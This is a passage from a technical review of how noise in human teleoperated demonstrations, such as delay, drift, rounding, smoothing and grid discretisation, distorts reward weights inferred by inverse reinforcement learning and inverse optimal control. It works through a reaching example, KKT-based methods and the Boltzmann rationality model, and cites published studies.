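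The operators could not feel these forces because the equipment provided no touch feedback. Xu and colleagues gave them additional side views for tasks with a lot of contact. An operator who has to judge force by eye is likely to press less consistently than one who can feel it.

### Delay between the hand and the robot

Delay causes an error that grows with speed. Suppose the video reaches the operator 100 ms late and commands take another 100 ms to reach the robot. If the cup moves at 20 cm/s, the operator sees it 2 cm behind its true position, and it travels another 2 cm before the robot receives the correction. A file that pairs each command with the robot's state on arrival therefore puts the cup 4 cm ahead of where the operator saw it, even before counting human reaction time. The error is the same each time the movement is repeated at that speed.

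*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) measured how network problems affect performance. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students steered a wire through a model of blood vessels in 480 attempts under 15 network conditions. Delay alone had little effect. Operators reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts at each one-way delay, 15 ms and 300 ms. Errors such as entering the wrong vessel rose slightly with the longer delay, from 0.56 to 0.84 per attempt.

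Losing data had a larger effect. When the network lost 5% of data packets, operators succeeded in 28 of 32 attempts and made 1.19 errors per attempt. All eight clinicians considered this condition unacceptable. In the worst combination, with a 250 ms delay, more variable timing, some packet loss and half the bandwidth, operators succeeded in 25 of 32 attempts and made 1.91 errors per attempt.

These results may understate how much delay matters in faster tasks. A person steering a wire can stop and wait for the image to catch up, but a person flipping an object in a pan cannot. The success rates also do not reflect some of the damage to the data, since an operator can reach the target by a path full of corrections for network problems.

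### Slow drift and short bursts

*Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* expresses the drift and bursts mentioned earlier as an equation, which its experiments use to add noise to clean simulated demonstrations. If aₜ is the clean action at step t, the noisy action is

ãₜ = aₜ + λₜ(1 − mₜ)[(s₀ + k|aₜ|)nₜ + bₜ], with nₜ = ρnₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

The term nₜ is slow drift. Each step keeps a fraction ρ of the previous drift and adds a new random error εₜ. The factor s₀ + k|aₜ| makes the drift larger for larger actions, as in signal-dependent noise. The term bₜ is zero except in short bursts of two to five steps, which represent quick corrections. λₜ reduces the noise towards the end of the task, and mₜ switches it off at critical moments, such as when the gripper closes.

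The model uses ρ between 0.40 and 0.65 for mild noise and between 0.60 and 0.90 for severe noise. These values are design choices informed by motor control research, not measurements of particular operators. The model also keeps every noisy demonstration successful, which is unrealistic for hard tasks. When people teleoperated a real robot to stack thin blocks, about half their attempts succeeded.

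Errors that drift cannot be treated as independent between time steps. Suppose each action is a small displacement with an error of 1 mm. After 100 independent errors, the final position is typically off by 10 mm. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between successive errors, it is typically off by about 41 mm, because neighbouring errors tend to point the same way.

Drift also reduces the amount of evidence in a recording. For long recordings, the average of n drifting errors has (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance of the average of n independent errors. This ratio is 4 for ρ = 0.6 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. When ρ = 0.9, 100 steps give only about as much information about the average error as five independent observations, so a learner that treats all 100 as independent will be far too confident.

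Researchers nevertheless often assume that noise is independent between time steps. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) makes this assumption about measurement noise, though it allows the errors in states and commands to be related within a step. The assumption may be reasonable for a sensor's electronic noise, but it is a poor one for a drifting hand, because the error at one step carries over to the next.

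### Rounding and differencing

Rounding a position to the nearest multiple of q leaves an error between −q/2 and q/2. If every error in that range is equally likely, the average squared error is q²/12, so the standard deviation is q/√12. A tracker that records whole millimetres therefore adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 mm. The formula doesn't apply when the hand is still. A hand resting at 10.3 mm is recorded as 10 mm every time, so the error is a fixed offset of 0.3 mm.

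Rounding in stored numbers rarely matters for positions, because the common 32-bit floating-point format can represent a position near 1 m to about 0.0001 mm. The format is unsuitable for clock times, though. Computers often count time in seconds since 1970, now about 1.8 billion, and at that size neighbouring 32-bit values are 128 seconds apart. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by storing times as whole nanoseconds and subtracting them before converting the differences to milliseconds.

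Small position errors become much larger when a learner uses them to calculate speed. Velocity is the difference between two neighbouring positions divided by the time step Δt. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ², so the velocity error is √2σ/Δt. Acceleration uses three positions:

acceleration ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/Δt².

The variances add up to (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ², so the error is √6σ/Δt². The same reasoning gives √20σ/Δt³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

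The table below gives the results for a position error of 0.5 mm and 50 recordings per second. The last column gives the true peak values for a 32 cm reach lasting 0.8 seconds, assuming the hand starts and ends at rest and follows the path with the least total squared jerk.

| Quantity | Standard deviation of the error | True peak value |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 35 mm/s | 750 mm/s |
| Acceleration | 3.1 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
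| Jerk | 280 m/s³ | 38 m/s³ |

The velocity is still usable, but the error in acceleration is larger than the movement's peak acceleration, and the error in jerk is more than seven times the true peak jerk. Recording faster increases these errors unless the position error also falls. At 100 Hz, the velocity error doubles, the acceleration error quadruples and the jerk error increases eightfold.

Theories of movement often use these quantities. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) considers five possible costs for a reaching arm: the squares of joint velocity, hand velocity, joint torque, change in torque, and joint jerk. Calculating torque from recorded motion requires acceleration, and the errors do not cancel because the costs are squares.

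Differencing also gives neighbouring velocity errors a correlation of −0.5, even when the position errors are independent. If a recorded position is too high, the velocity just before it is too high and the velocity just after it is too low.

Recording slowly also adds error. When sampled at 50 Hz, a 48 Hz vibration looks identical to a 2 Hz one, so a trembling motor can look like a slow sway of the hand. Different parts of a system may also record at different rates. Xu and colleagues controlled their robots at 60 Hz but supplied camera images at 20 Hz. Even without other delays, the latest image could be almost 50 ms old, and a hand moving at 30 cm/s travels 1.5 cm in 50 ms.

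### What smoothing removes

Researchers usually deal with noisy derivatives by smoothing the positions before differentiating. Replacing each position with the average of five neighbouring positions reduces independent errors by 55% and the velocity error in the example from 35 to 7 mm/s. But it also reduces a real 3 mm correction lasting two recordings to at most 1.2 mm.

Smoothing barely affects drift. If ρ = 0.9, a five-step average reduces the standard deviation of the drift by only about 8%. In the drift equation from the paper on spectral decomposition, about 71% to 93% of the variance lies in the slowest 30% of frequencies when ρ is between 0.6 and 0.9. This does not fit the paper's description of its artificial noise as affecting mainly fast movements. Because most of the drift is slow, smoothing can remove an operator's quick corrections while leaving most of the error that made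 them necessary.

*Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* shows the effect of too much smoothing on one successful demonstration of a robot pushing a dart into a target. The researchers divided the recorded demonstration into blocks of 64 steps, expressed each block as a sum of 64 slow and fast waves, removed the fastest waves and replayed the result.

The dart still landed near the centre with up to 32 waves removed. With 40 to 48 removed, it landed increasingly off-centre. With 52 or more removed, it fell increasingly short and eventually failed to touch the target, although the robot still moved in the right direction. The final alignment depended on fast movements that contributed little to the overall path. A single demonstration cannot establish how much smoothing is safe for other tasks. When an operator sets down a cup, for example, smoothing could remove a quick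 adjustment near the edge that may be the best evidence that the operator cares about a fall.

### What a grid hides

Many IRL methods require a finite list of states, so researchers divide continuous space into cells. If the cells on a table are 5 cm wide, a cup 1 cm from the edge and a cup 4 cm from the edge can be in the same state. The learned reward is then the same for both, however precise the demonstrations are. Two cups 1 mm apart are in different states if a cell boundary lies between them.

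Movement between cells adds further error. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, divided the angles and speeds of a simulated pendulum into cells. For each cell and action, they calculated where the pendulum would go from the cell's centre in a fixed time, then rounded the result to a cell, so each transition introduced a new rounding error. More cells made the final position more accurate. Longer time steps did too, because the same movement then needed fewer transitions.

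The simulated pendulum can get stuck in one grid cell if the time step is too short. On a grid of 100 cells, each cell covered a speed range of 1.2 radians per second. To get from the centre of a cell to the next cell within 0.2 seconds, the pendulum needed an acceleration of 3 radians per second squared. The strongest control action supplied only 2, and gravity could add at most 1, so most transitions returned the pendulum to the same cell.

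A coarse grid can be enough when the goal is to identify a forbidden region of states rather than a complete reward. Stocking and colleagues did this for the pendulum. With a suitable time step, grids of 100 to 1,600 cells all placed the true region among the five most likely candidates after nine demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) presents a related method that allows for random movement but works only on a grid, and leaves continuous states to future work.

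Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, give a condition for how closely spaced the points must be. Their algorithm checks at selected points that the demonstrated action is better than every alternative. Suppose that some reward of standard size gives the demonstrated action an advantage of at least β everywhere, and that the advantage changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. (This ρ is unrelated to the one for drift.) If every state is within a distance c of a checked point, the advantage can fall by at most cρ between checks. The guarantee therefore requires

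β > cρ,

as well as sufficiently accurate estimates of how the environment behaves. If β = 0.04 and ρ = 0.8, c must be less than 0.05. An interval of length 2 then needs more than 40 points under their rule. In seven dimensions, the same spacing would need more than 40⁷ points, or about 160 billion. Dexter and colleagues show that the problem becomes easier if the environment separates into independent parts with few dimensions each.

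The guarantee covers the error from checking a finite number of points but not human error, because it assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. It also assumes a finite set of actions. If actions are continuous, there are usually alternatives arbitrarily close to the best action and almost as good, so β is zero and no spacing between points is fine enough for the guarantee to hold. Even where the guarantee applies, more than one reward function can still explain the same policy.

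### "Optimal" demonstrations from a computer

Researchers often test IRL methods on computed demonstrations because they then know the true reward. These demonstrations contain no human error, but they are only approximately optimal.

Dividing time into steps is one approximation. Bečanović and colleagues use Euler's method, which treats the state and the command as constant during each step. Suppose a hand starts at rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. It should travel 240 mm, but Euler's method with steps of 0.02 seconds gives 228 mm. A solver using this method finds the best movement for a slightly different physical system.

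The solver also has to stop at some point. Near the best command u*, a cost typically has the form

J(u) = J*[1 + ((u − u*)/u*)²],

where J* is the lowest possible cost. If the solver stops when the cost is within one millionth of J*, the command can still be wrong by one thousandth. Costs are flat near their minimum, so a very small error in cost allows a much larger error in movement.

In practice, solvers may stop much earlier. Stocking and colleagues stopped theirs after ten iterations. They ran it from three random starting points, kept the best result and discarded cases in which the pendulum didn't reach its goal. This was a reasonable choice because their method tolerates imperfect demonstrations, but calling the data "optimal" would overstate their quality.

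A motor controller can add error even when the planned path is optimal. In a test described in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023), a simulated robot arm used a controller to move between the points of an optimal trajectory. The resulting movement was no longer optimal and satisfied the mathematical conditions for optimality less closely.

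Small errors matter most to methods that require those conditions to hold exactly. Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 25 cm/s and the best movement runs at that limit. With continuous noise, the recorded speed will practically never be exactly 25 cm/s. Rickenbach and colleagues point out that a standard method would then treat the limit as irrelevant, which can cause large errors in the estimated cost. Rounding can cause the opposite mistake, because a tracker that records whole centimetres per second would show a robot moving at 24.6 cm/s as exactly at its limit.

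## How does an error in a demonstration become an error in the reward?

A learner that assumes demonstrations are exactly optimal looks for a reward that makes the recorded movement the best one available. Any error in the movement therefore changes the inferred reward, and the change can be large even for a simple reach.

### A reach with one unknown weight

Suppose a person reaches for a target g = 10 cm away and stops after a distance a. The person's cost (the reward with its sign reversed) adds the squared miss to the squared effort, multiplied by a weight w:

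J(a) = (a − g)² + w a².

The slope of this cost is 2(a − g) + 2wa. It is zero at the best reach,

a* = g/(1 + w),

so a person who dislikes effort stops slightly short. A learner that knows g and assumes an optimal reach can solve for the weight:

ŵ = g/a − 1.

If the true weight is 0.1, the best reach is 9.09 cm. The table shows what the learner infers when the person misses that point.

| Error in the reach | Distance reached | Inferred weight |
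|---|---|---|
| None | 9.09 cm | 0.100 |
| 0.5 cm short | 8.59 cm | 0.164 |
| 0.5 cm long | 9.59 cm | 0.043 |
| 1 cm long | 10.09 cm | −0.009 |

An error of 0.5 cm in the reach, or about 5%, changes the weight by about 60%. The only evidence of the person's dislike of effort is the 0.91 cm gap between the best reach and the target, and the error is more than half of that gap. For small errors, the percentage error in the weight is (1 + w)/w times the percentage error in the reach. This factor is 2 for w = 1, 11 for w = 0.1 and 101 for w = 0.01, so mild preferences are the hardest to measure.

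In the last row, the learner infers that the person enjoys effort. If the reaches are normally distributed around the best one with a standard deviation of 1 cm, 18% of them give a negative weight. A robot that makes the same one-dimensional reach would do little harm with the last row's weight, since it would aim for 10.09 cm. But suppose the robot has two joints whose movements add up to the reach, and the weight sets the penalty on the squared movement of each. It could swing one joint forwards and the other backwards by the same amount without moving the hand. With a negative weight, ever larger swings would keep raising the reward, so no best movement would exist.

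### The general formula

The same reasoning applies to a whole movement with several weights. Let x be the list of all positions and commands in the movement, and θ the list of unknown weights. One weight must be fixed, here the weight on the squared miss, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which movement is best.

At the best movement x*, the slope of the cost is zero in every direction. The learner receives x* + δ instead, where δ is the error, and looks for weights θ + Δθ that make the slope zero there. The implicit function theorem, a result in calculus about how the solution of an equation shifts when its inputs shift, gives the first-order relationship:

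J_xx δ + J_xθ Δθ ≈ 0.

J_xx is the second derivative of the cost in the trajectory, which describes how sharply the slope changes as the movement departs from the best one. J_xθ is the mixed second derivative. It has one column for each weight, which describes how the slope changes when that weight increases. Solving for the error in the weights gives

Δθ ≈ −(J_xθ)⁺ J_xx δ.

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution when a movement has more numbers than there are weights. In the reaching example, J_xx = 2.2 and J_xθ = 18.2, so each centimetre of overshoot lowers the weight by about 0.12. For the reach that stops 0.5 cm short, the formula predicts a weight of 0.160, close to the exact value of 0.164.

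The error in the weights is large when a feature's weight barely affects the behaviour, because its column in J_xθ is close to zero. For example, if an operator's best path never comes near a laptop, almost any penalty for passing over the laptop fits the demonstration, and a small wobble in the path can greatly change the inferred penalty.

The error in the learned weights is also large when two features change the behaviour in nearly the same way. Suppose that raising a velocity weight by one changes the slope by (1, 0), and raising a jerk weight by one changes it by (1, 0.1). If an error in the movement changes the slope by (0, 0.01), the learner has to lower the jerk weight by 0.1 and raise the velocity weight by 0.1 to cancel it. Each weight changes by ten times as much as the slope did, although their sum stays the same.

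Bečanović and colleagues found this problem when they inferred five weights from a single simulated reach of a two-joint arm, after adding noise of 0.1° to 10° to the joint angles. At some noise levels, the recovered weights were wrong even though the recovered trajectory closely matched the true one. They attribute this to correlated features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, and describe it as overfitting. The wrong weights may do no harm if the same arm repeats the same reach, but they could produce a poor movement in a task where the two features have different effects.

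Researchers can check for such problems before trusting the weights. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, build a "recovery matrix" that links the observed part of a trajectory to the weights. The matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains, indicates whether the observations are enough to recover the weights. Noise makes rank less informative, because random errors can make two nearly identical equations look independent. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* instead uses singular values, which measure how strongly each combination of weights affects the equations. If noise can change the equations as much as a particular combination of weights does, the data can't determine that combination.

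### Variance and bias

Random errors make the inferred weight vary from one demonstration to the next. If the reaches have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the weight inferred from a single reach has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging 37 reaches reduces this to 0.01, or 10% of the true weight. But if a person always reaches 0.5 cm too far, the learner infers a weight of 0.043 no matter how many times the person repeats the task.

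Random errors can also cause bias, depending on how the learner combines the demonstrations. Suppose that half of the reaches are 1 cm short of the best one and half are 1 cm long, so the errors average exactly zero. Three reasonable procedures give different weights:

| Procedure | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Average the reaches, then infer the weight | 0.100 |
| Infer a weight from each reach, then average the weights | 0.113 |
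| Choose the weight that makes the sum of the squared slopes smallest | 0.087 |

The second procedure gives too high a weight because the formula g/a − 1 is curved, so a short reach raises the weight by more than an equally long one lowers it. The third gives too low a weight because squaring the slopes also squares the noise. With many reaches, its answer approaches

1 + ŵ = (1 + w) × a*²/(a*² + σ²),

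where σ² is the variance of the errors. More reaches bring the learner closer to the wrong value. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the weight approaches 0.049, and with 3 cm it approaches −0.008.

Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. The noise affects the quantities used to make the prediction as well as the quantity to be predicted, whereas in ordinary regression it affects only the quantity to be predicted. The fraction in the formula has the same form as the earlier fraction for how sensor noise weakens the responses of copied policies.

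### Feature matching and unchosen effort

Squares cause the same difficulty in feature matching, the approach that Abbeel and Ng introduced. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, describe how it works. The learner first adds up each feature along the demonstration, such as the squared effort at every moment. The list of totals is the feature vector. The learner then repeats two steps:

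1. It finds weights under which the demonstration costs less than every movement it has tried so far, by as wide a margin as possible.
2. It computes the best movement for those weights and adds it to the list.

The algorithm stops when the margin is nearly zero. By then, at least one of the policies it has found has a feature vector close to the demonstrator's.

This works well if the person chose the features in the recording. But if the person intends a and the recording shows a + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ², the average of the squared feature is

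E[(a + ε)²] = a² + σ².

Noise raises the average of any squared feature by the variance of the noise, however many demonstrations there are. In the reaching example, scatter of 1 cm barely changes the average squared effort, from 82.6 to 83.6 cm², but more than doubles the average squared miss, from 0.83 to 1.83 cm². A policy can match both averages only if its reaches average 9.09 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so a robot that matches them would have to reproduce the person's unsteadiness.

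The inflation is much worse for jerk. In the earlier example of a smooth 32 cm reach, the true average squared jerk is about 280 (m/s³)², and differencing the noisy positions adds about 78,000. The measured value is therefore roughly 280 times the true one, and the learned reward could include little or no penalty for jerky movement.

If the noise comes from the sensor, the extra jerk never happened. If it comes from the person's muscles, the extra effort and jerk were real, but the person did not choose them. A squared feature alone does not distinguish between these cases.

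When the size of the sensor noise is known, the learner can subtract its effect. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends this idea to more complicated features. Its method approximates the problem with polynomials, so it needs the averages of various powers of the states and actions. Higher powers need larger corrections. If a sensor measures a true value a with bell-curve noise of mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average fourth power of its readings is a⁴ + 6a²σ² + 3σ⁴. The method estimates the true averages from two sets of equations, one describing how the sensor adds noise and the other describing how the system moves, and then infers the cost from those estimates.

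Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the correct cost as the data and the accuracy of the approximation increase. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that only the recording is noisy. The noise must also have a known distribution that is the same at every moment and independent of the movement. Noise from a calibrated sensor might satisfy these conditions, but a person's signal-dependent noise would not.

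### What averaging repairs

Averaging the trajectories before computing the features avoids most of the inflation. With n independent demonstrations, the square of the average reach exceeds the true square by σ²/n, compared with σ² for the average of the squares. For 25 reaches with a scatter σ of 1 cm, the excess falls from 1 cm² to 0.04 cm².

However, the average movement can differ from the intended one. Suppose a person makes two identical 32 cm reaches, but starts one 0.2 seconds later than the other. Each has a peak speed of 750 mm/s, while their average has a peak of about 660 mm/s and lasts longer. A reward function learned from this average might favor slow movements. Aligning the start times would fix this example, but not one in which the timing of a correction halfway through the reach varies.

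Averaging also fails when errors can go in only one direction. Suppose a person tries to stop at a barrier 8 cm away, with scatter of 0.5 cm, and the barrier blocks every reach that would have gone further. The average reach is then 7.8 cm, however many attempts the person makes.

Finally, the average may mislead the learner even when it is exactly what the person intended. A person who allows for signal-dependent noise aims short of the target, just as someone who dislikes effort does.

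### Inferring weights from the optimality conditions

Feature matching has to compute a new best movement for every set of weights it tries, which can take a long time. A faster alternative is to put the recorded movement straight into the mathematical conditions that a best movement satisfies. For problems with constraints, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They give each constraint a multiplier, a number that describes how strongly the constraint holds the movement back. At a best movement:

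- the slope of the cost and the effects of the constraints cancel, which is called stationarity;
- the movement respects every constraint;
- no multiplier is negative;
- the multiplier is zero for any limit that the movement doesn't reach, which is called complementary slackness.

If the cost is a weighted sum of known features, the stationarity conditions are linear equations in the weights and multipliers. Solving them is called inverse KKT. With noisy data, the equations usually have no exact solution. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) uses the standard remedy of minimising the sum of the squared violations of stationarity. Johnson and colleagues take a similar approach for problems without limits on states or commands, assuming that the recording is perfect and that the person is only approximately optimal.

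This procedure, the third in the table of inferred weights, gave 0.087 instead of 0.1. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that such methods can converge to the wrong weights even with unlimited data. The methods minimise the recorded movement's suboptimality, but noise changes the movement itself. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) adds that noise makes the recorded data more suboptimal, so weights chosen to minimise this suboptimality partly fit the noise.

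Aswani and colleagues instead estimate the weights together with a cleaned version of each movement. The algorithm minimises the distance between each cleaned movement and the recorded one, while requiring the cleaned movement to be exactly optimal for the weights. In the reaching example, this gives the correct weight of 0.1. They prove that the estimate converges to the true weights if the noise averages zero, different weights lead to different behaviour, and the underlying problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has no misleading local minimum. However, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

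Inverse KKT also magnifies noise in directions where the cost rises steeply. For a cost on squared jerk, making a wobble three times as fast multiplies its cost by 729. Suppose a movement has a slow part and a fast wobble, and the cost has a slope with respect to each. Each unit of error changes the slope by 1 for the slow part and by 1,000 for the wobble, while raising the weight by 1 changes both slopes by 1. An error of 0.01 in the wobble then changes its slope by 10, and inverse KKT changes the weight by 5 to compensate. A method that compares movements directly would change the weight by only 0.00001, because the weight has almost no effect on the best amount of wobble.

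This may help explain a result that Bečanović and colleagues cite, in which noise of only 0.1° in the joint angles caused large errors in the weights and trajectories that inverse KKT recovered. They also criticise earlier studies for rarely checking whether the recovered weights reproduce the person's movement. Their method searches for the weights and a cleaned movement at the same time, much as Aswani and colleagues propose. In their simulation, the error in the recovered trajectory grew in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.4°. The method took 0.55 seconds on average, against 8.2 seconds for a standard method that re-solves the control problem for every set of weights. They tested it on one simple arm without limits on its movement, so they describe the results as preliminary.

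Comparing movements directly does not remove all the effects of noise. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) tested an algorithm that inferred three weights from simulated walking. When the researchers used the inferred weights to regenerate the optimal walk, sensor noise caused the largest error of all the conditions tested.

Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, compared standard inverse KKT with joint estimation of the weights and the intended commands. They simulated a mass on a spring, a steered vehicle and the control of blood glucose, and added noise to the commands. At the largest noise level, 20% of the average command, the typical errors were as follows, with command errors in units that differ between systems.

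| System | Weights: inverse KKT | Weights: joint estimation | Commands: plain average | Commands: joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2.89 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Steered vehicle | 3.18 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Blood glucose | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.25 | 0.41 |

Joint estimation gave better weights for all three systems. For the vehicle, however, it estimated the commands no more accurately than a plain average did, so applying inverse KKT to the averaged commands might have given much of the same improvement. The comparison does not include this. In the glucose model, the plain average was about eight times less accurate than joint estimation. The insulin dose can't be negative, so the noise is lopsided and averaging does not cancel it.

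### When noise hides a constraint

As in the earlier case of a robot's speed limit, small errors can make the learner ignore a constraint. To see the effect on the inferred weight, return to the reaching example, with a barrier at 8 cm. A person with w = 0.1 would like to reach 9.09 cm but has to stop at the barrier. Stationarity now includes the barrier's multiplier λ:

2(a − g) + 2wa + λ = 0.

At a = 8 cm, λ = 4 − 16w. Since λ cannot be negative, the reach shows only that w is at most 0.25. If the recorded reach is 7.9 cm, however, the learner treats the person as having stopped before the barrier. Complementary slackness then makes λ zero, and the learner infers w = 0.266, wrongly attributing the barrier's effect to a strong dislike of effort. If the recorded reach is 8.1 cm, complementary slackness again makes λ zero, and the learner infers w = 0.235.

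A simple fix is to replace any recorded value beyond a limit with the limit itself. This corrects the 8.1 cm recording but not the 7.9 cm one.

*Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (Menner and Zeilinger, 2020) infers which limits the person's intended movement reached. It assumes the person's commands are optimal on average, with errors that follow a bell curve. Checking every combination of limits would take too long, since even one limit over ten time steps gives 1,024 combinations. The algorithm first calculates how well a movement that reaches no limits can fit the data. For each limit, it then calculates the best possible fit for a movement that reaches that limit, and discards the limit if this fit is no better.

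This works only if the demonstrations are varied enough. If the 7.9 cm reach were the only recording, the algorithm would discard the barrier, because a weight of 0.266 explains that reach perfectly. A second reach of 4.55 cm towards a target at 5 cm would imply a weight of 0.1, making it much more likely that the barrier stopped the first reach.

The method in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, the 2025 paper by Rickenbach and colleagues, avoids deciding whether the person reached each limit. It replaces the limit with a penalty for crossing it. In the reaching example, the penalty is

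ρ × max(0, a − 8),

where ρ is its strength. If ρ is at least as large as the true multiplier, 2.4, the best reach is still exactly 8 cm. The learner treats ρ as another unknown weight. Rickenbach and colleagues prove that with perfect demonstrations, this gives the same reward weights as ordinary inverse KKT.

With noisy demonstrations, the method uses the average penalty over the noise. The slope of the original penalty jumps from 0 to ρ at the barrier, but the slope of the average penalty rises gradually and equals ρ times the probability that a noisy reach crosses the barrier. If the average recorded reach is 7.9 cm and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the slope is 0.31ρ. The barrier therefore remains in the equations, and the learner can adjust ρ to account for its effect. The size of the noise determines how gradually the slope rises, so this needs no manual tuning. In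 the form presented, the method handles only constraints that are linear in the states and commands.

Rickenbach and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, with ten noisy demonstrations in each trial and ten trials per condition. The true weights lay between 3 and 10. The table gives the average error in the weights when the noise was 5% or 10% of the average command.

| System | Noise | Standard inverse KKT | Values beyond the limit moved to it | Constraint relaxation |
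|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Steered vehicle | 5% | 373 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Steered vehicle | 10% | 435 | 66.7 | 0.64 |

With 0.01% noise, all three methods had errors of 0.01 or less, so standard inverse KKT works when the data are almost perfect. At 5% noise, its errors were large. For the pendulum, the true weights on angle, speed and effort were 10, 5 and 7. The standard method's error of 8.60 equals √(5² + 7²), which suggests that it gave speed and effort zero weight.

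The simple fix did slightly better than constraint relaxation for the mass on a spring, though the difference was small compared with the variation between trials. It helped little with the pendulum and was unreliable for the vehicle, where its error of 66.7 had a standard deviation of 173.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from relaxing the constraint, because the new method also averages the slopes over all the demonstrations before squaring them, while the other two methods square first. In the reaching example without a barrier, this change alone would correct the weight from 0.087 to 0.1. The simulated noise averaged zero, so the results do not show how the method would perform with an operator who consistently overshoots.

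Errors in the learner's model of the equipment can also affect the reward. Rickenbach and colleagues gave the learner a vehicle length that was wrong by up to 5%. Even with almost no noise, the error in the weights rose from zero to 2.74 for standard inverse KKT and to 0.45 for constraint relaxation.

Such errors can grow when the learner has to predict far ahead. Dexter and colleagues prove that if an estimate of how the environment behaves is wrong by ε, the error in the quantities their algorithm uses to compare actions is at most 2ε/(1 − γΔ)², where γ is the discount factor and Δ is an upper limit on the size of the matrices that describe the environment. This bound is 200ε when γΔ = 0.9 and 20,000ε when γΔ = 0.99.

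## What does the standard model of a noisy demonstrator assume?

A learner can include the person's errors in its model of their behaviour, so that it treats an imperfect reach as improbable instead of as proof of a different reward. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more probable than worse ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns language models trained on people's preferences, calls it the standard model of human decision-making. In continuous movement, however, it implies a particular pattern of errors that an unsteady hand may not produce.

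### The formula and the likelihood

For a single decision, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of action a in state s as

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions. The inverse temperature β describes how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any action. If the person chooses between two actions whose expected returns differ by one unit, they pick the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

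Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula for whole trajectories by starting from feature matching. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, because it adds no preferences beyond those that the features require. The result is

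P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

Here f(τ) is the vector of feature totals for trajectory τ, and θ is the vector of reward weights. The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. There is no separate β because scaling the weights has the same effect as changing β.

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For n demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

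L(θ) = Σᵢ θ·f(τᵢ) − n log Z(θ).

The slope of L is n times the difference between the average features in the demonstrations and the average features that the model predicts. The learner therefore raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and stops when the two averages match. If each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum.

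In the earlier reaching example, the Boltzmann model recovers the true weight on effort despite the noise. Let θ₁ be the penalty on the squared miss and θ₂ the penalty on squared effort. The model predicts a bell curve of reaches with mean gθ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂) and variance 1/(2(θ₁ + θ₂)). If the recorded reaches average 9.09 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best fit is θ₁ = 0.455 and θ₂ = 0.045. The ratio θ₂/θ₁ is 0.1, which is the true weight. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, both penalties fall to a quarter of those values but the ratio is still 0.1, whereas minimising the squared slopes would have given 0.049. The Boltzmann model does better because it treats the scatter as unreliability rather than as a different attitude to effort.

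### Tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes

Listing every trajectory is impractical in a long task. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. With β written out, its equations are

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

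and the person takes action a with probability exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Ordinary planning would set V(s) to the value of the best action. The soft version is higher when a state offers several good actions. At β = 1, for example, two actions worth zero each give V = log 2, or about 0.69.

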